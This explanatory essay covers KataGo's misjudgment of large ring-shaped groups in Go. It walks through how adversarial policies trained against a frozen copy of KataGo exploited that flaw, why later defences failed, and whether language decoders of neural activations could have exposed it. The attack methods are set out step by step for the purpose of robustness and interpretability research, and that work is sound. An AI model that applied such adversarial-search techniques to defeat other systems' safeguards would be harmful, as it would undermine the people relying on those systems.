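# KataGo's cyclic-group blind spot as a test for language decoders of neural activations

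## Go, KataGo and language decoders

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go, and on even terms it beats every human player. In 2022 researchers trained weaker programs solely to beat it, and this exposed a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges. When its own stones form a large closed ring, it can keep treating them as safe until the opponent captures them all, even though an amateur can see the danger. The error had not shown up in KataGo's ordinary games. KataGo evaluates each position with a neural network, which computes millions of intermediate numbers called activations. Since 2024 researchers have been training language models, called language decoders, to answer questions about such activations. Could a language decoder have revealed KataGo's mistake before anyone exploited it?

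The phrase "on even terms" is needed because KataGo lost a match in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game, a head start that Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, put at about 18 points. He had chosen the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". In the deciding game he played quietly for territory and protected his lead. He did not exploit a blind spot, meaning a class of positions on which the network is confidently and systematically wrong.

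### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. KataGo's creator, Wu (2019), explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and that the player who moved second receives a bonus, called komi, of typically 7.5 points.

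Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines of the board form a group; diagonal contact does not count. An empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. The ko rule prevents endless repetition by forbidding a capture that would restore the previous position.

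An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Once a group's outside liberties are gone, the opponent can capture it by playing in its only eye, which takes its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes can't be captured this way, because a stone played in either eye would have no liberties and the group would still have the other eye. A group that has two eyes, or can certainly make them, is alive. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even if its stones stay on the board until the end of the game, as they often do when both players see that it can't be saved. A group's true status is therefore what would happen to it under correct play.

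When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first loses. Good players count liberties by how many moves the opponent would realistically need to make the capture. Wu called this number "fighting liberties" in comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of a different Go network called Leela Zero. His example is a group with two literal liberties, one of which is an eye. An attacking stone played on the other would put itself in atari unless the attacker first made a connecting move. Capture therefore takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. This matters when looking for a "liberty count" inside a network, because the network may well track fighting liberties, the more useful quantity.

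Ten black stones along the edge of a rectangle three points high and four wide, in the middle of the board, form a small cyclic group. Each stone touches two others, so the connections form a loop, which encloses two points. If a white stone sits on one of those points, the group has fifteen liberties, fourteen around the outside and the empty point within. If White then fills the fourteen outside points with stones that are safe from capture, the group is in atari. Black can capture the white stone inside, but that leaves eleven black stones with a single one-point eye, and White plays into it and takes all eleven. Unless Black could have broken out or made a second eye somewhere, the group was already dead when it had fifteen liberties.

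If one corner stone of that ring were missing, the other nine would still form one group and enclose the same two points. The group's liberties would drop from fifteen to fourteen, and the only other change would be that the loop was open. To a human player the two positions are nearly the same, and neither is hard to read.

The rings in the games that KataGo lost were much larger and had a whole enemy group inside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project page for the attack, the attacker builds a group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring.

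### What KataGo receives, computes and learns

KataGo combines a neural network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead, with a search that uses those evaluations to explore future moves. The network's input includes more than the positions of the stones. Wu lists 18 yes-or-no layers, each with one entry for every point on the board, and ten numbers that describe the game as a whole.

| Input | What the network receives |
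|---|---|
| Stones | The points that hold the current player's stones, and those that hold the opponent's |
| Liberties | Three layers, for stones with exactly one, exactly two and exactly three liberties |
| Ladders | Stones that a run of inescapable ataris would capture, now and one or two turns ago, and moves that would catch the opponent in such a run |
| Pass-alive areas | Areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes there |
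| Ko and history | Points where ko forbids a move, and the last five moves |
| Rules of the game | Komi, the version of the ko rule, and whether a player may capture their own stones |

The liberty layers give the network an exact count only for groups with three liberties or fewer. Ordinary program code counts the liberties and marks the stones, whatever the group's shape. The network has to estimate higher counts itself. For a large ring, the exact count may arrive too late to help, since a group can be past saving when it still has far more than three liberties. The layers also make decoded liberty counts harder to interpret. A correct "two liberties" recovered from the network's activations could be copied from the input, while the network would have to compute an estimate of seven itself.

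Leela Zero receives no such counts. In his comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu pointed to positions, already known to Leela Zero's developers, in which the program failed to detect that a large group was in atari. He took them as a sign that these networks learn many rules of thumb instead of a general method of counting. These positions were some earlier evidence of trouble with large groups, though in a program without the counts that KataGo receives.

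Wu's 2019 list predates the network that the attackers beat. The KataGo project's history of its training runs fills most of the gap. The long run of 2019 and 2020 kept the game-specific inputs, most of which are in the paper, and the public run that followed continued from where it ended. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that the 2022 network also had the liberty layers.

The input passes into the trunk, the shared body of the network. The trunk is a stack of blocks, 20 of them at the end of Wu's 2019 run, and it carries a list of numbers for every point on the board, 256 in the larger networks. Each ordinary block applies two convolutions, each of which computes a point's new numbers from the old numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information can therefore travel at most two points per ordinary block. A few blocks add global pooling, which takes averages and maxima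 over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. The design has no built-in routine for following a group from stone to stone and counting its liberties. The network has to estimate the liberties of a big ring from many local calculations, plus some whole-board summaries that do not record where anything is.

The trunk's output feeds several heads, small sets of layers that each produce one kind of prediction. The policy head gives a probability for every possible move. The value head predicts who will win and by how much. The ownership head gives each point a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the current player will own the point at the end of the game and −1 means the opponent will. If every stone of a ring has a value near 1 when its owner is to move, the network in effect predicts that the ring will live.

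The network's "belief" refers to predictions of this kind, meaning the status or result that its outputs and later computation are based on, whether or not it is correct. The word does not imply that the network has a mind.

To choose a move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position, walks down the tree, and at each step takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

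$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average of the network's predicted results for the positions already examined after that move, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has followed it. The first term favours moves with good predicted results so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for the moves leading to it. The number of visits is the number of positions the program examines before it makes a move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which reported the attack, estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time played like a top-100 European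 player with no search and, with 4,096 visits, far better than any human. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the same network to evaluate positions. If the network misjudges a ring in every position along a line of play, further visits mostly repeat the mistake until the search reaches the capture.

KataGo learned by playing itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Wu's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The policy head learned to predict which moves the search would favour. The value head learned from the winner of each game, and the ownership head from which player held each point at the end. Ownership gives much more detailed feedback than a win or loss, because an error in one corner produces a correction for that corner. In shorter comparison runs, Wu found that training without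 the ownership and score targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

KataGo learns all this from games in which both players share one network. If neither side ever threatens a large ring, no game ends with the ring captured, so training never corrects the prediction that the ring will live. Wu added variety by randomising openings, komi and board sizes, and by having the program try some unlikely moves so that it would learn how to answer them. None of these measures was aimed at rings, and Wu had no obvious reason to target them.

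KataGo is a series of networks. Its training site lists 944 from the public run that began in November 2020, trained on about 95 million games. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, reports a newer design that uses the transformer architecture of large language models. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the main run has included hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack since December 2022. A fair test of whether anyone could have found the blind spot in advance therefore has to use a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, from before that month. These checkpoints are available because the project publishes its entire training history.

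### Activations, probes and decoders

Activations are the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers for a given input. In a KataGo trunk with 256 numbers per point, each block outputs 361 × 256, or 92,416, numbers on a full-sized board. These numbers are unlabelled, but some have a meaning that a Go player can recognise. In the same comments on Leela Zero, Wu recalled an early experiment with a small network trained only to predict the next move in human games, not the winner or the territory. When he drew some of its activations as a picture of the board, they closely resembled a map of the territory each player would own.

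The usual tool for checking such impressions is the probe, a small classifier that reads one chosen property from activations. For example, the property might be whether the stone on a given point belongs to a living group. A researcher collects many positions where the answer is known and records the activations $h$ at that point. The researcher then fits the probe by finding weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is high where the answer is yes and low where it is no. On a new position, the probe needs only the activations. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* cites a 2022 study by DeepMind and Google Brain that applied linear probes to the chess network AlphaZero. The probes detected many human chess concepts and showed which layers contained them and when they had appeared in training.

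A probe tests only for what its maker thought to look for, which limits its use for finding mistakes that nobody suspects. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the rest of the network uses it.

Language decoders loosen the first of these restrictions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues had introduced the year before, and trained language models to take another model's activations as part of a prompt. In their simplest example, the model under study reads a film review, and the researchers copy three lists of activations from its layer 18. The decoder's prompt contains the layer number, three placeholder symbols and a plain-English question about whether the sentiment is positive. The software adds the copied activations to the decoder's own at the placeholders,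 early in the decoder's processing. The decoder then answers in words without seeing the review.

The decoder learns to answer questions about activations from examples with known answers, about a million in this case. These included questions about instructions that the model under study had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after a passage. The trained decoder also accepts questions that were not among the examples, but it may not answer them well. Karvonen and colleagues used language models both as the decoder and as the model under study. KataGo's activations are laid out like a Go board and have no connection with words, so a decoder for KataGo would need an additional part to convert them into a form that a language model can use.

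A decoder of this kind differs from a program that comments on Go positions. The commentary program receives the board and should describe it accurately, whereas the decoder receives KataGo's activations and should accurately describe KataGo. If a ring is dead but the network treats it as alive, a good commentary program will report that it is dead, and a good decoder will report that it is alive. The network's error is revealed only when someone compares the two answers. A decoder can fail at this without anyone noticing, because the activations also encode the positions of the stones. A decoder that has learned some Go could reconstruct the board from them and comment on that instead.

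To be useful here, a language decoder would have to report something that KataGo's output heads leave out, such as how many liberties or eyes the network's computation assigns to a group. The obvious objection to using a decoder is that KataGo has an ownership head, so anyone who had shown it a doomed ring in 2021 could have read off the false prediction directly. But nobody had a reason to show it one, and a decoder that only repeats "this group is alive" wouldn't give them a reason, because that is what one expects to hear about most large groups in a strong program's games. If the decoder's output were "alive, with four eyes" for a ring that plainly has one, an amateur would look again.

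## How adversarial policies beat KataGo with cyclic groups

Wang and colleagues discovered KataGo's trouble with rings by training a second, much smaller network to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, then studying the games the smaller network won. Researchers call such a player an adversarial policy, or adversary, and its fixed opponent the victim. The resources the search required matter as much as the result, because a language decoder meant to find flaws of this kind would have to compete with it.

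### Training against a frozen opponent

The main victim was the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which had 40 blocks and 256 numbers per point. The adversary's network had 6 blocks and 96 numbers per point. The attackers could run the victim's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

In KataGo's self-play, when one side finds a trick, the other loses games to it, and training tends to remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, so any weakness remained while the adversary learned to exploit it. They trained the adversary only on data from its own turns. Data from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

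The adversary searches before each move, much as KataGo does, but with a different model of the opponent. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it would itself. That is a poor assumption about a far stronger player with one peculiar weakness. So whenever the adversary's search reaches a position $x$ where the victim is to move, the software runs the victim's network on $x$ and draws the reply $c$ from the victim's policy head:

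$$c \sim P_{\text{victim}}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

On the adversary's turns, the search applies KataGo's usual formula with the adversary's own network. The averages $V$ and the counts $N$ include only finished games and positions where the adversary moves next. With 600 visits per move, the adversary can look for lines that would fail against a perfect opponent but succeed against KataGo, because the simulated victim makes the same mistakes as the real victim.

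When the adversary plans its moves, it simulates a victim that plays straight from its policy head, without search, and is therefore weaker than a victim that searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used it only in side experiments. In the main results against a searching KataGo, the adversary was therefore planning for a weaker opponent than the one it faced.

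The adversary began with random weights, and a random player loses nearly every game against a strong one. It could still learn because it used KataGo's extra training targets, such as ownership, which teach a network something even from lost games, and because it faced gradually stronger victims. For the cyclic-group attack, the first victim was a six-block checkpoint from early in KataGo's training, playing without search. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint. After it reached the 2022 network, the victim's search budget grew in steps, mostly by doubling, from 2 visits to 131,072, and the win rate needed to advance soon rose to 75%.

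### From premature passing to rings

The first attack this method produced exploited the scoring rules rather than cyclic groups. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them, but under the computer rules in these experiments, a program scored the board almost as it stood, removing only stones inside provably safe areas. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo dominated. KataGo, far ahead by human standards, passed. The adversary then passed too, and most of KataGo's territory did not count because the stray stones were still there.

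This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 GPU days of training (a GPU day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day). KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, though it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Some observers suspected that KataGo was only following human etiquette when it passed in a won game. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained under the same rules used in the games it lost. Still, the exploit worked well only when KataGo searched very little. The standard version of the adversary won just 15% of the time when KataGo searched 8 positions per move, and could not exploit it at all when it searched 32.

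The attackers blocked the trick with a manual patch that forbade KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was safe however many moves the opponent made there. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. The patch left KataGo about as strong as before, but it created a new weakness in seki, a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones. The right move there may be to pass, which the patched program could not do. In a side experiment, one adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched KataGo consistently but lost to the unpatched one.

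The main run against the patched victim took longer to find an attack that worked. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating a KataGo that played without search. It did this by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties, with many stones in atari around them, but most of these groups were not rings. By about 270 million steps it was mostly capturing rings, although it still struggled against a KataGo that searched. It began to win consistently against search only near 500 million steps, by building traps in which the decisive mistake came more moves before the capture.

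Wang and colleagues also tried four simpler, hand-written players, which filled the edge of the board, moved in a spiral, played at random or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo played black without search. None of the four had much success against the patched version.

### How often it won, and at what cost

The finished adversary kept its 600 visits throughout these tests, while the victim's search varied.

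| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The unpatched results rule out the patch as the cause. The last two rows come from few games. With 36 wins in 50, the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable against a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. *Cyclic attack*, the page of game records on the project's website, shows six wins at ten million visits by large margins, from about 90 to 168 points.

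More search helped KataGo. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600. Those positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against victims that searched much less. Wang and colleagues then took five games that the finished adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits at the last position in each game where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

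Training the ring adversary took 2,223 GPU days, and the attackers could not know in advance what flaw it would find. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the victim had taken at least 15,881 GPU days, so the attack used at most 14% as much compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later raised the estimate for the victim to 21,681 GPU days, which would make the share about 10%. Much of the adversary's compute went to running the victim's deep searches late in the curriculum. The adversary needed only about a million training games, less than 2% of the number used to train the victim. A version trained with about half the compute, 1,206 GPU days, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

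The adversary is bad at Go, which is evidence that the attackers had not just found a way to train a strong player with less compute. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 points with White. The team also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was handicapped in these games because its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo. But the adversary did not transfer well even between KataGo checkpoints, and the attackers doubted that a better model of humans would have made much difference.

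### A lost game, and what KataGo predicted

Kellin Pelrine, the expert-level player on the team, annotated one typical game in *Game analysis*. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, against an earlier version of the adversary. The adversary opened poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. Pelrine agreed that Black would have had a large advantage in a high-level human match.

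At move 20 White began a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that Go players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edges, leaving the centre to Black. Black surrounded the small group, as a strong player would. At move 74 White began using those supposedly dead stones to encircle Black in turn. Over more than a hundred moves it closed in on the black stones in the top left, which by then formed a ring.

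At move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the right move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer be saved. White won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

In games like this, KataGo usually predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, then switched to predicting a loss, often just one move before the capture. In a second game on the same page, where KataGo had 4,096 visits, its prediction swung back and forth during a ko fight.

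| Move | KataGo's predicted chance of winning |
|---|---:|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Under 1% |
| 254 | Over 99% |
| 266 | Under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273. Its own predictions in such games moved much more slowly and were less confident.

Some of KataGo's early confidence was justified. Before move 189 of the annotated game, Black was winning, provided that it defended the ring in time. A 99% forecast was therefore right assuming correct play, but it failed to predict KataGo's later mistake. After move 189, the forecast was wrong even by that standard. Wang and colleagues averaged the victim's prediction error over many lost games and found it high until 40 or 50 moves from the end. They measured error against the final result, so their average mixes misjudgments of the position with failures to predict KataGo's own play. Anyone grading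 a decoder's answers about a ring will have to separate these two kinds of error.

KataGo's wins are also weak evidence that it recognised the danger. Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one the adversary had still led KataGo to form a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo escaped, but mostly with moves it might have played anyway to finish a game it was already winning.

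### Other programs, and people who copied the attack

The flaw might have been a quirk of KataGo's weights, so the attackers tried the same adversary, without retraining it, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

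Pelrine got much further by learning the method himself from the adversary's games and then playing without computer assistance. *Human games* records his wins against KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. That KataGo network was newer than the original victim and at least as strong. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available there. He lost the other game because he had given away too much elsewhere on the board, even though he captured the ring. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a top professional would beat practically anyone.

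He followed the adversary's pattern, surrounding the ring only loosely at first and making its capture certain before the program defended. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In one of the KGS games, the ring could no longer be saved even though it still had several liberties, and the capture came dozens of moves later. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. So a person can learn the attack, and it does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one program's quirks.

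That makes the late discovery of the cyclic-group flaw more striking. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody before them had exploited either this flaw or the passing flaw. A user could still have seen KataGo misjudge a cyclic group and not pursued it, though such groups are rare in normal play.

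### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training. He had selected them from the adversary's games and created variations in which the same group had more or fewer liberties. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games began from these positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players reported new versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

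Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary again, against the repaired networks. After a further 1,155 GPU days, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now placed them along one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues, a team that included several of the original attackers, tested this defence on later networks and added two defences of their own. They required a repaired program to beat the old adversary, to resist a new one trained against it, at least if that training used little compute, and to avoid losing through mistakes that an ordinary human player would not make. None of the defences met this standard.

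| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as share of victim's |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
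| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that an attack started from. The attackers used different training schedules against the 2023 and 2024 networks, so the higher win rate against the later network in the first rows may only reflect a better attack, not a KataGo that was easier to beat. The rates are still below the original attack's 97% at 4,096 visits, so the seeded positions probably did make KataGo harder to exploit.

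The gift attack, which did not use rings, came from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on them. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, in a situation where KataGo then has to capture one stone back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues could not see what KataGo would have gained from the gift even without the rule. The attack weakened when KataGo searched more. But it was a second blind spot in a network that had already had a year of repairs for the first, so a tool tuned to find rings could miss the next flaw.

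For their second defence, they started from the original victim and adversary, trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this cycle nine times. In each round, 18% of the victim's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 visits, each new victim could usually beat every earlier adversary. Yet the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits.

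Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final victim with an adversary that had never played the intermediate ones. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds of training gave some protection when combined with search. They named it the "atari" attack because it leaves so many stones in atari. It looks different on the board, but it is still an attack on a cyclic group, as KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The training also weakened the network's ordinary play. The original 2022 network, which had no defence, beat the final victim in 66% of their games at 4,096 visits.

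For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design in which every point can draw on every other point directly. All the programs known to fall for rings seemed to use convolutions, so convolutions were a possible cause. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, puts the new program just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against a similar program, still won 2.5% of games when the new program had 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its total training compute was more than four times the victim's, making this the least compute-efficient of the attacks, although the retraining alone used less compute than training the victim. The result is strong evidence that convolutions are not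 the sole cause of the vulnerability.

Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur could stop all of these attacks virtually every time. Against the ring attacks on the May 2024 network and the vision transformer, and against the last adversary in the nine-round series, a human defender can capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Against the atari attack, the defender only has to avoid filling their own last liberty. The repaired networks had learned to handle the particular rings they trained on. When an adversary changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human, the defence often failed.

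### The networks of 2025 and 2026

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed considerably since. In March 2026, KataGo's training site announced a strong new network, trained mostly on the project's public data with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). A much larger network followed in April and became the strongest on the site with a reliable rating. Transformer-based networks came out around the end of July. AI Sensei reported that they made fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but did not mention cyclic groups.

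No one appears to have published an adversarial test of any of these networks. Their ratings don't show how well they would hold up against an adversary, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and the network beaten in 2022 was also the strongest at the time.

The closest recent evidence comes from a program other than KataGo. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One network alternated transformer blocks with convolutional ones, and the other used only convolutions. Both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of the games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one, which suggests that the right kind of transformer may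 help. But these were small networks that had learned from human games, and nobody retrained the adversary against them, as was done to break the earlier defences.

The 2026 networks would probably resist the 2022 adversary, since the public training data has included rings for years. It is unknown whether they would resist a new adversary, and past results make it unwise to assume they would. But the networks are larger and some have a new design, so the old win rates can't be assumed to apply to the KataGo that people download today.

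## What KataGo gets wrong about cyclic groups, and where in the network

KataGo's ownership head can show that the network treats a doomed ring as alive, but not why. Grading a language decoder's explanation of the error requires knowing the cause. "Alive, with four eyes" is a correct reading of KataGo only if something in the network's computation represents the ring as having four eyes. If the network has the right number of eyes and goes wrong at a later step, the same answer is a plausible invention. Researchers have proposed several accounts of the error, and one team has looked for it in the activations. The evidence rules out some versions of these accounts but does not yet establish which one is correct.

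### Evidence that the loop matters

The positions that KataGo misjudges are crowded and full of large groups short of liberties, so the closed loop might not be what causes the error. Wu checked this by editing the positions, and reported in a 2023 comment, posted under the name polytope, that the misjudgment goes away when he breaks the ring, even if the group inside still can't get out. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or inside, shared with the enclosed group. He was replying to a reader who doubted that loops were the whole story, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu thought that KataGo's success on those problems and consistent failure on large loops pointed to the loop as the cause. He gave an illustration but didn't say how many positions he checked, so this is an expert's report of his own checks.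 The activation study described below supports it with a few published pairs.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and suggested that the network still processes it as a ring. A later attack, called the "atari" attack, used rings held together partly by bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points between the pairs, the owner can connect them by playing on the other. The network probably treats stones as connected when it predicts that they will end up connected. A decoder's answer about "the group" may therefore refer to more stones than the rules count as one group.

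Closing a loop can also make a group actually safer. An eye is false when the stones around it are not all connected, so the opponent can threaten some of them separately and force their owner to fill the eye. If those stones connect the long way round, through a ring, the threat fails and the eye is real. When Wu wrote ring positions for KataGo's training, he included examples with different numbers of what he called "false" (but actually real) eyes. A network is therefore sometimes right to raise its estimate of a group's safety when a loop closes, so a test of the error has to compare positions in which the group's true status stays the same.

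### Four explanations and what a decoder would find

One possible explanation, from Wu, is that the network overcounts the liberties or eyes of a cyclic group. If so, a decoder that read KataGo correctly would report inflated counts while the ring is intact and normal counts once it is broken.

Tseng and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of the best Go programs to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. They inferred this from games, without examining activations. KataGo's outputs change when a closed ring opens, so the network can tell the two apart and the claim is not literally true. Still, the network may not mark a group as a loop in a way that later layers could use to correct their estimates. That would also explain why a count goes wrong, so the two accounts are compatible. A decoder is poorly suited to testing this explanation, because it could trace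 the ring from the stone positions in the activations and answer "yes, it is a loop" even if KataGo's own computation never traces it.

The network may instead contain the correct information but not use it. The decoder would then report "two liberties" and "alive" for the same ring. KataGo has done something similar in positions from the gift attack. Wu found that the network's raw predictions there did not change when he changed the rule on repeated positions, although the input includes that rule.

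The last possible explanation is limited look-ahead, since the capture may be too many moves away. If so, the network would represent the ring's current state correctly, and breaking the loop would make no difference as long as the capture stayed equally far away.

| Explanation | Decoder's report on a doomed, intact ring | After someone breaks the ring, with the true status unchanged |
|---|---|---|
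| Overcounting | Too many liberties or eyes; alive | Roughly correct numbers; dead |
| No usable feature for loops | No reliable sign of a loop beyond the stones themselves; alive | The same lack of a sign, though the status may change |
| Correct information, unused | Correct numbers; alive | Correct numbers; dead |
| Capture too far ahead | Correct numbers; no capture expected | The same report |

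These are predictions for an ideal decoder, and nobody has yet run the comparison.

Look-ahead is the easiest factor to assess from games. Wang and colleagues took 25 games that an earlier version of their adversary had won against KataGo using 1,600 visits, and 25 that the finished adversary had won against KataGo using 10 million. In each game, they found the last move at which KataGo could still have won, then counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at 10 million, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). The adversary evidently needed longer traps to beat a program that looked further ahead.

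But these sequences aren't long for a program that searches millions of positions. In six of the games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake. KataGo chose the wrong move in all six with 5,000 visits and in four with 100,000. With 500,000 visits it solved five. It still failed the sixth at a million visits and solved it at 2.5 million. A capture of dozens of stones three moves away should be among the first things a guided search examines, so the network must have steered the search elsewhere. Limited look-ahead helps explain why search doesn't correct the network's mistake, but not why the network misjudges the ring or why opening the loop corrects the evaluation.

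### How a local count could go round in circles

Wu's explanation starts from the short reach of convolutions, which means that information about a distant stone has to arrive through a series of neighbours. He suggested that the network uses some of its channels to pass liberty counts along connected stones in each direction. The network keeps 256 numbers for every point on the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the points. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, it would pass a count of four to its western neighbour.

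A simple version can be worked out by hand. Take 12 stones in a row, with three liberties between them, each touching only one stone. In every round, each stone sends a number to the neighbour on either side: its own liberties plus whatever it last received from the opposite side. If stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ liberties of its own, its estimate of the group's total after $t$ rounds is

$$T_i(t)=\ell_i+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell_{i-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell_{i+k}$$

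A row has nothing beyond either end, so those terms are zero. After at most 11 rounds, every stone has received information from every other stone once, and all of them have the correct total of three.

If the ends are joined to make a ring, stone 1 follows stone 12 and the sums never stop growing. For a stone with no liberties of its own, the estimate is about right after five or six rounds, when the messages from the two directions meet on the far side. But the messages keep going. After 12 rounds, each direction has delivered all three liberties, so the stone's total is six. After 24 rounds, it is 12. The messages don't record where a liberty came from, so the same liberties are counted again each time they come round.

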